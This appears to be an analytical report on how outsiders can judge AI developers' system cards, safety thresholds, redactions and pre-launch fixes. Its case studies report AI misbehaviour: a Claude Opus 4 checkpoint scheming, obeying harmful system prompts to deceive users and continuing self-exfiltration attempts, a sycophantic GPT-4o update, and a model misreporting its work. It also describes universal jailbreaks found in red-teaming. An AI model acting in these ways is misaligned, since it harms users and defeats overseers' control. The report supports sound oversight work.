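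To tell whether a developer launches on time because it catches problems early, an outsider has to look for evidence of that earlier work. A developer that does catch problems early should be able to list faults it found in particular checkpoints, say what it changed, and give the results of repeating the tests. It should also be able to tell a journalist or customer when a test result last changed its plans. If nobody at the company can think of an example, its record of punctual launches looks less reassuring.

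## What a system card shows and what it leaves out

A developer that catches faults early has records of the tests that caught them, and outsiders can expect to find those records in the system card. They are useful as evidence only if the developer describes each test in enough detail for outsiders to judge the conclusion.

A system card's length is a poor guide to how well it lets outsiders check a safety claim. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages, and thezvi's *GPT 5.5* found OpenAI's card for that model stingy compared with Anthropic's. But a reader worried about one danger mainly needs one well-documented test, which can fit on a page.

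### A checklist for full publication

For each danger they care about, readers can look for eight things:

1. The version tested, and which safeguards it had.
2. The method, and the number of trials.
3. The elicitation, such as the attempts, tools and computing budget the model had.
4. A baseline, meaning the score of human experts or an earlier model on the same test.
5. The result that would have crossed the risk threshold.
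6. Findings that reflect badly on the model.
7. What the company redacted, and why.
8. How the results led to the decision.

Some of this is standard advice. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), asks evaluators to state what a test is for and to document their metrics, data and procedures. The checklist also covers the company's reasoning, because a company can ignore even a perfectly reported test.

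### How a missing item can mislead

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, and Fable 5.1's are stricter. A company that didn't name the version it tested could report only accurate numbers and still present Fable 5.1's refusals as proof that the model can't do a task.

A 0% success rate is stronger evidence that a model can't do a task when it comes from more trials. If a model fails 10 times out of 10, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. After 300 failures out of 300, that upper limit falls to about 1%. If a system card reports both results only as "0%", readers can't tell them apart. Developers sometimes rely on very few trials. In its 2025 report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic called its network-hacking challenges key indicators of catastrophic risk, yet the full results for one set covered only four challenges. The model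 solved the one easy challenge and one of the three medium ones.

Weak elicitation can produce a reassuring score from a dangerous model. Suppose a company tests a model on 50 hacking tasks and sets its threshold at 50%. The model can't solve 20 of the tasks and has a one-in-three chance per attempt of solving each of the other 30. With one attempt per task it solves about 10, so the company reports 20% and appears to be well below the threshold. But an attacker who can see that an attack failed will try again. With five attempts, the chance of solving each of those 30 tasks at least once is 1 − (2/3)⁵, or about 87%, so the model solves about 26 tasks, or 52%, and crosses the threshold.

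Google DeepMind once reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. Because test conditions can change a score this much, even a small correction to a system card can matter. Six days after publishing its card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic changed the description of one test from a limit of 1 million tokens to no token limit.

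A score of 60% on a virology test could be comforting or alarming, depending on whether experts score 90% or 40%. Readers also need to know what result would have changed the company's conclusion. In 2025 OpenAI published results from four biology tests of its o3 model. The model did well on one that OpenAI thought was becoming too easy, and matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, but it did not explain why these results put o3 below its threshold or what result would have put it above.

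Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro had a similar gap. It gave scores on six multiple-choice tests of chemical, biological and related knowledge, with no human comparison, and concluded that the model was not yet dangerous. Many tests in Anthropic's reports that year had thresholds, but the company mostly did not explain what the thresholds meant or which tests its conclusion depended on. All three companies may have been right about their models, but their published results mostly did not support their conclusions. This would have been easy to fix, since each company presumably had reasons for its conclusion and could have published them.

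A system card can mislead by leaving out bad results. If a model improves on 15 tests and gets worse on 5, a company that publishes only the 15 can truthfully write that the model improved on every reported test. Unmarked redactions have much the same effect, because readers cannot tell a deleted test from one that nobody ran.

### Scoring the Claude Opus 5.5 card

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model as performing at the level of Fable 5.1 on most work and costing 40% less to run than Opus 5. The table scores what Anthropic says about thresholds, hacking and misuse in the system card's opening summary. Many customers and reporters will read only that summary. Readers can look for anything missing from it in the chapters that follow.

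| Item | What Anthropic provides in the summary | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Version tested | Tests of agents ran without the extra safeguards used in production; the influence-campaign test used a "helpful-only" variant | Mostly there |
| Method and trials | Kinds of test, but no trial counts for the threshold decisions | Partly there |
| Elicitation | Reduced safety training for the influence-campaign test; no attempts or budgets for the threshold tests | Partly there |
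| Baseline | Constant comparison with Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1; comparison with Anthropic's researchers in words only | Mostly there |
| Result that would cross | A sustained 2× acceleration for AI research; no figure for biology | Half there |
| Unfavourable findings | Several, including the lowest refusal rate for malicious agent requests | There |
| Redactions | None mentioned; the alignment conclusion relies on a separate Risk Report, which has a redacted public version | Missing |
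| Link to the decision | Same biological safeguards as Fable 5.1; a wider margin against jailbreaks in hacking | There |

The unfavourable findings are the best part of a system card. When Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 on coding and computer use without the extra safeguards, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. In long conversations, it had got worse at handling requests about surveillance and influence operations, though better on biological weapons. It also gave harmful answers to single harmful requests slightly more often than Opus 5, mainly when the requests were about illegal drugs.

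News coverage can omit this kind of detail. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reported that the model tried to get around its assigned limits about 85% less often than Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1, but it did not mention the low refusal rate. Readers also need a base rate to interpret the 85%. Per 1,000 runs, attempts could have fallen from 200 to 30, or from 2 to fewer than 1, and a customer might reasonably act differently in the two cases.

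Publishing the refusal result should count in Anthropic's favour. Suppose a company with a real process would publish something this unflattering 60% of the time, and a company without one would do so 25% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 2.4, which would raise a reader's confidence that the process is real from 50% to 71%. As before, these probabilities are only illustrative. The model on sale also has extra safeguards, so the finding is less damaging than it sounds and easier to admit.

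The phrase "we report", which Anthropic uses for its better results, needs more careful reading. Anthropic writes that Opus 5.5 meets or exceeds two earlier models on all the hacking tests "we report", and does at least about as well as Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test "we report". (Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page.) The wording is accurate, but it would also be accurate if Anthropic had run other tests and left them out. There may be no other tests, but a journalist could usefully ask.

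### How Anthropic argues that the thresholds were not crossed

For biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic relies on a comparison. Its CB-1 threshold concerns help with making known weapons, and it treats Opus 5.5 as having reached that. CB-2 concerns novel weapons. The argument that Opus 5.5 is below CB-2 has four steps:

1. Mythos 5.1 is below CB-2 because it has certain disqualifying weaknesses.
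2. Opus 5.5 differs only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the tests.
3. Opus 5.5 did not improve on several of those weaknesses.
4. The weaknesses limit how well the model can stand in for scarce human experts.

This is better than a statement that the new model resembles the old one, because a biologist could check whether a particular weakness is still there. But the word "several" implies that Opus 5.5 may have improved on others. The summary leaves open whether one remaining weakness is enough to keep the model below CB-2. If it takes a combination of them, an improvement on some could matter a great deal.

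A skilled user might also be able to work around the weaknesses. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi relays Anthropic's explanation that the earlier Opus 5 was held back in biology because it checked its own work unproductively and judged the size of tasks poorly. A colleague can correct faults like these by telling the model to stop checking or to keep the job small, and the well-resourced teams that CB-2 is about could supply such a colleague. The most informative test would therefore pair the model with a capable scientist who has had time to learn its habits.

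The first step depends on the Mythos 5.1 card of September 1, in which Anthropic wrote that it held its CB-2 judgement "with some uncertainty". Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* card, from June, had called the same judgement much less clear than for previous models. The summary for Opus 5.5, published three weeks after the Mythos 5.1 card, gives the conclusion about CB-2 without the uncertainty. An argument from comparison cannot be more certain than the judgement it starts from, so the uncertainty still applies to Opus 5.5.

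Comparing each new model with a recent one can also let models cross a danger threshold unnoticed. Suppose the threshold is 100 on a scale of true ability, the first model is at 70, and each new model adds 8 points. If the company's tests can't reliably detect a difference of less than 10, it can accurately describe every new model as only modestly different from the last, even though the fourth new model, at 102, is over the threshold. Anthropic published five cards that raise this concern between late May and late September 2026, and in most of them it judged the new model at least partly against a recent one. thezvi accepted this reasoning for Opus 5, as long as the model being cheaper and faster doesn't change the answer. That seems right for a single release, but the argument gets weaker each time Anthropic reuses it, unless the company also occasionally tests its models against a fixed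 standard, such as a panel of human specialists.

A comparison between models can leave out important information, as the test of covert influence campaigns shows. The Opus 5.5 summary says that a variant of the model with reduced safety training was slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1 at running a simulated campaign. The Mythos 5.1 card reports that the equivalent variant of that model scored within the range associated with one of Anthropic's own thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called that result inconclusive because models were already scoring near the top of the test and the people being manipulated were simulated. A reader needs both cards to learn that Opus 5.5 was being compared with a model that may have reached the threshold.

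Anthropic's threshold for concern about AI research is a sustained doubling in the pace of its development that it could attribute to AI. It says that its internal measures don't show one, but a reader of the summary can't tell whether they show 1.1 times or 1.9 times. To attribute any speed-up to AI, Anthropic also has to estimate how fast it would have moved without AI, which leaves a lot to judgement. METR estimated a doubled pace in November, but more staff and computing power could account for some of it. That estimate therefore doesn't contradict the card, though it suggests that Anthropic should state how far below the threshold it is. thezvi complained in July that the tests in this area were saturated, meaning that models had reached the top of the scale, and that Anthropic was "going on vibes".

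Anthropic adds that external testing was consistent with its conclusion on AI research. METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 on five tasks over 10 business days of access, but notes that the work was not meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. METR's results are evidence about the model's abilities, but a hurried reader of the summary could easily mistake them for a second opinion on the threshold decision.

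The thresholds have also changed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has sections on updated thresholds for both AI research and novel weapons. An update may be an improvement, but "not crossed" in May and "not crossed" in September may then refer to different thresholds. A company can address this by also reporting the result under the old threshold for at least one release after a change.

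Anthropic writes that its overall assessment "remains" that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low. In the earlier Mythos 5.1 card, it explained that it now rated this risk "low rather than very low", after disclosures about how models had behaved during hacking tests. Someone who reads only the later card would not know that Anthropic had recently raised its rating of the risk.

Outsiders can occasionally fill in what a system card leaves out. The Mythos 5.1 card describes Anthropic's training data only as a mix of public internet text, other datasets and AI-generated material. In *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, Tu (2026) gave several models the beginnings of little-studied bacterial proteins and asked for the next amino acid. Opus 5.5 and the later Fable 5.2 could predict it, but not when Tu shuffled the protein, and no other company's model could predict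 it. The latest Claude models also succeeded on 56 proteins first made public in August 2026. Tu infers that Anthropic trained them on large numbers of protein sequences. Predicting amino acids is a long way from designing a weapon, but anyone weighing the biology conclusion would want to know about such training, and with a detailed account of the training data they would not have to infer it.

Anthropic's conclusion on CB-2 is plausible but has less support than the summary suggests. The release is easier to defend because Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5.1, even though it had judged Opus 5.5 to be below the threshold. A mistaken judgement would therefore do less harm.

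### How late the card arrives

People who start using a model before its system card appears have to make that choice without the information in the card, and critics lose the chance to object while the launch is recent. A fair measure of the delay starts from the first day anyone outside the company could use the model, whatever the company called that stage.

| Release | First available | Card or first substantial safety results | Lag |
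|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 | September 22, 2026 | September 22, 2026 | 0 days |
| Meta, Llama 4 | April 5, 2025 | April 5, 2025 | 0 days |
| xAI, Grok 4 | July 9, 2025 | August 20, 2025 | 42 days |
| DeepSeek, R1 | January 20, 2025 | September 17, 2025 | 240 days |

The Meta, xAI and DeepSeek releases are from 2025, and the companies may have changed their practices since. DeepSeek published a technical paper with R1, but its substantial safety results came out only with the *Nature* version. Meta published its card on time, but the card described the kinds of dangerous ability Meta had looked for without giving scores. A company therefore deserves little credit for publishing a card at launch until somebody has checked the card against the checklist.

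Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on March 25, 2025, but did not publish a model card until about three weeks later, and the card was short. Before then, a Google executive told TechCrunch that the company considered the release "experimental", had already done safety testing, and would publish a card when the model became generally available. It is reasonable to try a model on a limited group first, but members of the public were already using this one. If the tests were complete, Google could have published a summary of them.

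OpenAI went further with GPT-4.1, which it released to software developers in April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson said the model would not get a separate card because it was not a frontier model. This reasoning has some merit, because OpenAI already had stronger models and running a full set of tests for every minor product would be wasteful. However, OpenAI alone decided what counted as "frontier", just as Google alone decided what counted as "experimental". A company that wants such exemptions to be credible could define them in its safety framework before it needs to use them. It could also publish a page naming the stronger model whose tests cover the weaker one.

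A system card published on time may still depend on documents published later. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 was public by February 6, 2026. The card's changelog lists two changes made on February 10. Anthropic added links to a report, published that day, on the risk that the model might sabotage its users' work. It also changed the description of an earlier commitment from covering "all future models" above a certain capability to covering "all future frontier models", explaining that this matched the original wording. The added word still makes the promise narrower, and readers know about the change only because Anthropic keeps a changelog.

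### Reviews that grade the documents

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from the research centre CRFM at Stanford University, compares what companies publish more systematically. In December 2025 it scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The mean score was 41 out of 100, down from 58 the year before but above the 37 of 2023. The researchers summarised the results in Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025).

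The fall is harder to interpret than that title suggests, because the researchers had made several indicators stricter and added new ones, and four of the companies, including DeepSeek and xAI, were in the index for the first time. A company could have published exactly what it did in 2024 and scored lower. Comparing companies within 2025 avoids this problem, but their reports were not all prepared the same way. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies submitted their own reports, while the index team prepared reports for the other six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI. A company that prepares its own report can point to disclosures that a researcher might miss.

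IBM deserves credit for coming first in the index, but its rank has little bearing on whether a frontier model could help someone build a weapon. The index covers many kinds of transparency, and a company can earn points for disclosures unrelated to catastrophic risk. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also discloses that one of its contributors, Kevin Klyman, joined Google in October 2025, after the scores were final, and that a colleague independently reviewed his work.

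In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could have improved a lot by copying their competitors.

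Stelling and colleagues found that every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. This helps explain the gaps in system cards. If a framework sets no measurable limit, the people writing the card cannot say which results would have exceeded the company's limit. They also found that most companies attached phrases such as "may consider" to major steps like pausing development, so a company can report a worrying result in its card and take no action without breaking any promise.

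The most useful tool for individual tests is a reporting standard. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out what a developer should disclose about its chemical and biological tests, including how it ran them and how the results informed its decisions. They consulted 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies, so a developer would find it hard to dismiss the standard as uninformed about its business. The standard initially covers only chemical and biological benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. A trial that measures how much a model helps people in a laboratory would need further rules.

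*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applies the standard to recent releases and makes a good case for wider disclosure. Several developers already share details with particular organisations, such as government AI institutes, but those testers sometimes have very little time. Publishing the details would let many more experts look for mistakes at their own pace.

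All these reviews grade documents, and a company may behave better or worse than its documents suggest. Stelling and colleagues list this as a limitation of their study, along with having scored only whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. Terse documents will earn even a careful company a low score, and a careless company can raise its score by hiring someone to address every criterion. Scores also go out of date. Anthropic's 34% was for a framework that still included the pause commitment the company removed in February 2026, and the December 2025 index covers Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3, which newer models have since replaced.

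A good score from reviewers adds little to a good system card, because the reviewers read the same published material as everyone else. The reviews are more useful for identifying what is missing. Stelling and colleagues, for example, publish the quotation and reasoning behind each of their 780 scores, so a customer can see where a supplier's promises are vague and ask about them before signing a contract.

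### What a company may reasonably withhold

Some details would be dangerous to publish. A set of test questions on growing a pathogen, printed with correct answers, would partly serve as instructions for doing it. A list of prompts that got past a filter is useful to attackers until the company fixes the filter. An attacker could even use a breakdown of scores by task to decide which parts of a project to give to the model. Keeping questions private also protects later tests, since a future model could learn the answers from the published card and get a meaningless score.

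This is a good argument for withholding the content of a test, but very little of the checklist concerns content. An attacker gains almost nothing from learning that a test had 120 questions, that the model had five attempts at each, or that specialists averaged 58%. A fully open card and a safe one are therefore nearly the same document. A company might write, for example:

> The model scored 41% on 120 questions about [one stage of producing a pathogen]. Specialists averaged 58%, and a score of 55% would have crossed our threshold. We have removed the questions and the name of the stage because they could help an attacker. The UK's AI Security Institute has read the full version and has said publicly that nothing we removed weakens our conclusion.

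The figures and the arrangement are invented. Readers of such an entry could see that the margin was 14 points and ask whether better elicitation would close it, without learning how to make anything. They could also ask the institute whether it agreed.

Companies also have commercial secrets, and they may be tempted to cite security when they remove them. A training method or the size of a model may be worth billions of dollars to a competitor but be of no use to a terrorist. A company is entitled to keep such things private, but it should give the real reason. It can label each cut "hazardous", "commercial" or "personal", and say roughly how much text it removed. If most of the cuts in a chapter on biological weapons were commercial, an outsider would have good reason to ask why.

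Someone outside the company then has to read the text it removed. That reviewer should be able to say publicly whether each cut matches its label and whether the full text supports the conclusion as well as the public text does. A reviewer who can only confirm having seen the full report adds little.

A company can also make it possible to check a redaction years later. When it publishes the card, it can include a cryptographic hash of the unredacted version, a short string of characters computed from the whole file. This costs almost nothing. Nobody can work back from the string to the text, but changing even one character of the file would produce a different string. If a court, a regulator or the company later releases the full document, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the document is the version that existed at launch. The hash can't prove that the document was accurate,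 but it does keep a company from improving its old test results after an accident without being detected.

Many redactions could also have an end date. Prompts that defeated a filter are far less sensitive once the company has withdrawn that filter and confirmed that its replacement blocks them. The company could commit to publishing the prompts at that point, so that readers could see both the original fault and the repair.

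## Whether fixes were made before launch

When developers disclose a fault, they usually say they have fixed it. That claim combines four events: a tester finds the fault, the developer fixes it, the same tester tries again, and the developer releases the fixed version. An outsider can look for evidence of each event separately.

| Event | Document that could prove it | How the chain breaks |
|---|---|---|
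| A tester finds a fault | The tester's own dated report, naming the checkpoint | The finding is too vague to stop a launch |
| The developer makes a remediation | A changelog or system card that names what changed | The developer patches only the reported examples |
| The same tester tries again | A second report, with the number of attempts | The developer does the retest itself |
| The developer releases the repaired version | A version number that matches the tested one, or a test of the public product | The released version differs, or the fix comes after launch |

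The second of these documents takes little effort to produce. OpenAI asked outside assessors to review how it had tried to make its August 2025 open-weight model dangerous. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company recorded which of the assessors' recommendations it adopted and gave reasons for rejecting the others. A reader can go through such a list item by item.

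### Which version the testers had

A company that keeps fixing faults until launch will release a newer version of its system than the one its outside testers saw. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risk, tested two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 between April 2 and April 9, 2026. OpenAI says in the model's card that these checkpoints differ slightly from the released version, and that SecureBio plans to repeat its tests on the released version. Apollo Research describes the versions of GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 that it examined as "near-final". The UK's AI Security Institute has considered doing most of its testing on earlier "proxy" models, but says that how similar a proxy must be is still an open scientific question.

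A change to a product during testing can distort the results. In the summer of 2025, SecureBio was testing ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. According to OpenAI's card for the product, partway through testing the agent appeared to stop working through long chains of searches and code and begin answering after one short step of reasoning. Its scores on the biology questions SecureBio was asking at the time fell below those of an older model, o3, which might have reassured someone who saw only the scores.

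Many safeguards are outside the model, in filters, account rules and product settings, so confirming that the tested checkpoint is the one released isn't enough. A fair standard would require the developer to freeze the whole product shortly before launch, repeat the tests for every fault it claims to have fixed, and disclose any later change. If the tests are automated, repeating them should take days rather than weeks.

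### OpenAI's testing with two governments

In 2025 OpenAI worked with the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the Department of Commerce. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) covers both projects, which are easy to confuse. UK AISI did most of the repeated testing. The widely quoted one-day fix followed a finding by CAISI and came after launch.

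In May, the UK institute began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. It was looking for *universal jailbreaks*, methods that unlock a whole class of forbidden answers instead of just one. OpenAI gave it prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models with some guardrails removed, internal policy guidance, and the reasoning of the AI systems that monitor conversations. OpenAI also switched off some protections so that the institute could attack others separately.

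The two teams met roughly once a week. The institute attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the institute attacked again. This produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product, and to others by changing how it enforced its policies or training its classifiers further. One group of faults came from product settings that let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation. Tests of the model alone would probably have missed those.

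The account describes the finding, fixing and retesting well, but it is less clear about dates. OpenAI says the work continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, but it does not date the individual fixes, so a given fix could have come after the first launch and before the second.

| Fix | ChatGPT Agent, launched July 17 | GPT-5, launched August 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Made between May and July 16 after a UK report | Before launch | Before launch |
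| Any made between July 17 and August 6 after a UK report | After launch | Before launch |
| Made after CAISI's report on ChatGPT Agent | After launch | Not applicable |

A VentureBeat article offers some support for the top row. It reported that red teams had found seven universal exploits in ChatGPT Agent, that 16 of the 110 attacks submitted by a group of outside biologists had exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds, and that engineers had deployed fixes before launch. The article appears to rely heavily on OpenAI's own system card, so it adds little independent evidence. It is safe to conclude that OpenAI made some of the repairs before each launch, but outsiders can't tell from these accounts whether it made all of them in time for ChatGPT Agent.

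OpenAI also reports the institute's conclusion that the safeguards became substantially stronger. By the end, finding a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags, which implies that such attacks still existed. OpenAI argues that its monitoring would probably get a real attacker banned before the attack was ready. That is plausible, but the institute tested with account bans switched off, so its tests didn't measure how well bans work. A banned user may also be able to open another account.

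SC Media reported that at least three groups of researchers claimed to have jailbroken GPT-5 after its release, despite about 5,000 hours of red-teaming. They may have bypassed different safeguards from the ones the institute tested, so their claims don't prove that the fixes to the biological safeguards failed.

CAISI's experts, by contrast, attacked ChatGPT Agent after it had launched, although early access had helped them learn how it was built. They found two vulnerabilities that could, in some circumstances, let a skilled attacker take control of the computers the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. Their attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day of hearing about them.

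That speed is good evidence that OpenAI had engineers ready to act on an outside report, but it isn't evidence that the fix came before launch. OpenAI counts the day from CAISI's report and doesn't say how long the product had been on sale by then. It also doesn't mention CAISI trying the attack again after the fix. NIST (2025), CAISI's parent agency, confirmed that the centre had identified security issues at OpenAI and Anthropic, but it didn't confirm the timing of the work and referred readers to the companies' own posts for the improvements.

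### Apollo's warning about Claude Opus 4

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it hired Apollo to test an early checkpoint for *scheming*, in which a model pursues a goal by deceiving or undermining the people in charge of it. Apollo found more strategic deception than in any other frontier model it had studied, and advised Anthropic not to deploy the checkpoint, even internally. Anthropic published that advice in the system card, along with an account of what had gone wrong.

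The early checkpoint was far too willing to obey harmful *system prompts*, the standing instructions that a business gives a model before a user's first message. While investigating, Anthropic found that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained such prompts. It restored the data and made several other changes to training, because it did not think the omission was the sole cause. In one of its tests, early checkpoints almost always followed instructions to deceive users, for example by selling them sham medical products. The final model did so about as rarely as previous Claude models.

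Apollo did not repeat its tests before launch, and Anthropic says in the card that it had no Apollo results for the final model. Anthropic relied instead on its own automated audits of similar scenarios, and concluded that the model's behaviour was "now roughly in line with other deployed models".

Apollo Research later tested the released model and reported the results on June 19, 2025, in *More Capable Models Are Better At In-Context Scheming*. Scheming had fallen by about half when the testers gave the model a goal without stressing it, or gave it no goal at all. It had not changed significantly when they told the model to pursue its goal above everything else. Even the lower rate was higher than any Sonnet model's. Anthropic was right that its fixes had helped, but its description of the result as "roughly in line" looks generous.

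A retest by the original tester also avoids a problem with Anthropic's own audit. In its pilot report on sabotage risk, Anthropic (2025) disclosed that it had used its audit tools to create a few dozen training prompts. A model trained on such prompts can pass the audit without having improved. Anthropic saw no appreciable effect and judged that there were too few prompts to matter, which is probably correct. The problem is much less likely with Apollo's tests, because Apollo had not shared their full details with Anthropic.

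Apollo has since said that it doesn't know whether its warning was right or overly cautious. It did not know how Anthropic had trained the model or what safeguards would surround it, and its tests make it hard to separate a model's ability to scheme from its inclination to do so. Apollo would now recommend that a developer investigate the cause and train the model further before deploying it. Anthropic did roughly that, but it did not have Apollo's second set of results on launch day.

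Anthropic disclosed that it had released a model with at least one fault largely unrepaired. Once the model believed that it had begun copying itself out of Anthropic's servers, it would generally continue. Anthropic added training against this behaviour very late, found it still largely present in the final model, and relied on its security to stop a real attempt. This disclosure is more useful to a customer than an assurance that the company "addressed" all findings.

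### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI launched an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, even though some of its expert testers had said that the update "felt" slightly off. The company weighed their unease against good results from automated tests and from a small group of users who had tried the update and liked it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had no launch test for *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to please its user at the expense of honesty or good advice.

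The rollout began on April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. The model was validating users' doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later described the launch as "the wrong call".

The testers' warning was easy to discount because it focused more on tone and style and did not mention sycophancy. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the part of training that kept sycophancy in check. A developer that retests ten fixes one at a time may therefore still release a combination that nobody has tested.

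OpenAI promised to treat deception, unreliability and similar faults as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was only qualitative. About 17 months later, it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model misreported its own work. That decision is consistent with the promise, but outsiders can't tell whether the promise led to it.

### Why Claude Fable 5 went offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and suspended it three days later. The immediate cause was a US government order that placed export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, and required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using either. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Willison (2026), a programmer running a script to detect the cutoff, lost access at 6:59 p.m.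 Pacific time.

The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get past Fable 5's safeguards. Their method led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that weaker models, including GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same code. If so, an attacker gained little. But Anthropic had set its filters to block such requests with a wide safety margin, and this method got past them.

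Anthropic then trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and, in Anthropic's words, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

This fix came after the model's June 9 launch but before it was rereleased on July 1, and a government tester was involved. That is more than Anthropic could show for Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic doesn't say whether the Amazon researchers tried again, or how many attempts the 99% figure is based on. The public also knows CAISI's verdict only through Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in getting the model back on sale.

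Anthropic admits that the fix, a new classifier, interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often. The admission makes it more believable that something changed, because a company that wanted only to look responsive would have preferred a fix its customers didn't notice.

A late fix matters more when the fault is serious. Anthropic is drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores a jailbreak on how much more it lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many harmful tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could obtain it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on at least the first two. Outsiders can ask the same questions of any company that calls a fault minor.

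### Fixes that cover only the reported attack

A developer can block every attack it hears about and leave the underlying weakness in place. This seems to have happened at least in part with GPT-5.6, the predecessor of GPT-6 Astra. According to a summary of OpenAI's system card by Penligent, a security vendor, the UK institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking tasks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the specific attacks reported to it before release, but the institute expected that more red-teaming would turn up similar ones.

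OpenAI therefore made these fixes before launch and could accurately say that it mitigated the reported attacks. But the institute kept breaking through in successive rounds, which suggests that OpenAI was blocking individual attacks faster than it was fixing the weakness behind them. The same question applies to Astra, where the stronger safeguards that OpenAI claims could fix the underlying weakness or only block known attacks.

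In November 2026, OpenAI adjusted GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals after the model became less resistant to jailbreaks. This change is less well documented. Before counting it as a completed fix, a reader should check whether the test that revealed the decline was run again after the adjustment, and what it showed.

### How many tries a retest needs

If an attack fails in all 300 tries against a repaired model, the upper limit on its true success rate is about 1%, at 95% confidence. An attack with a true success rate of 1% would fail 300 times in a row only about 4.9% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). When no tries succeed, dividing 3 by the number of tries gives the approximate limit, which is about 3% for 100 tries and 0.3% for 1,000.

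An attack that works 1% of the time can still be dangerous, because someone who automates 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success.

Showing that a fix worked by comparing results from before and after it takes more trials than most people expect. Suppose an attack succeeded 5 times in 100 before the fix and once in 100 after it. A company could truthfully advertise an 80% reduction, but that figure is based on only six successes. If the fix had done nothing, each success would have been equally likely to fall in the first batch or the second, so the chance of at least five falling in the first is 7 in 64, or about 11%. Fisher's exact test gives 10.6%. Statisticians usually want a figure below 5% before they rule out luck, so this result could still be chance.

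The same calculation for other results shows how much the number of tries matters:

| Successes before the fix | Successes after the fix | Chance of a fall at least this large if the fix did nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 5 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 10.6% |
| 5 in 100 | 0 in 100 | 3.0% |
| 10 in 200 | 2 in 200 | 1.8% |
| 25 in 500 | 5 in 500 | about 0.01% |

The first, third and last rows all show a fall from 5% to 1%. With 100 tries each before and after the fix, the fall could easily be luck, but with 500 it almost certainly isn't. The test in the first row was too small to show whether the fix worked.

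All these figures assume that the tries are independent. If a tester runs 30 slight variations on each of 10 attacks, and the variations mostly succeed or fail together, the 300 tries provide little more information than 10 would. If none succeeded, the upper limit would be nearer 26% than 1%.

Selective reporting can also mislead. Apollo Research compared the two versions of Opus 4 on seven tasks. In the setting that stressed the goal, the released model did better on four and worse on three. Anyone quoting only the four could have claimed that the fix worked, but Apollo pooled the results from all seven and found no significant difference. In the other setting, the model did better on five tasks and worse on one, and the pooled difference was significant.

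### Attackers who adapt

The 1% limit applies only to attacks like the ones in the test. A competent attacker changes methods after a few failures, and the 300 clean results don't show whether the new method works. A much larger sample wouldn't help either, because even 30,000 failures of an old attack don't make an untried attack any less likely to work.

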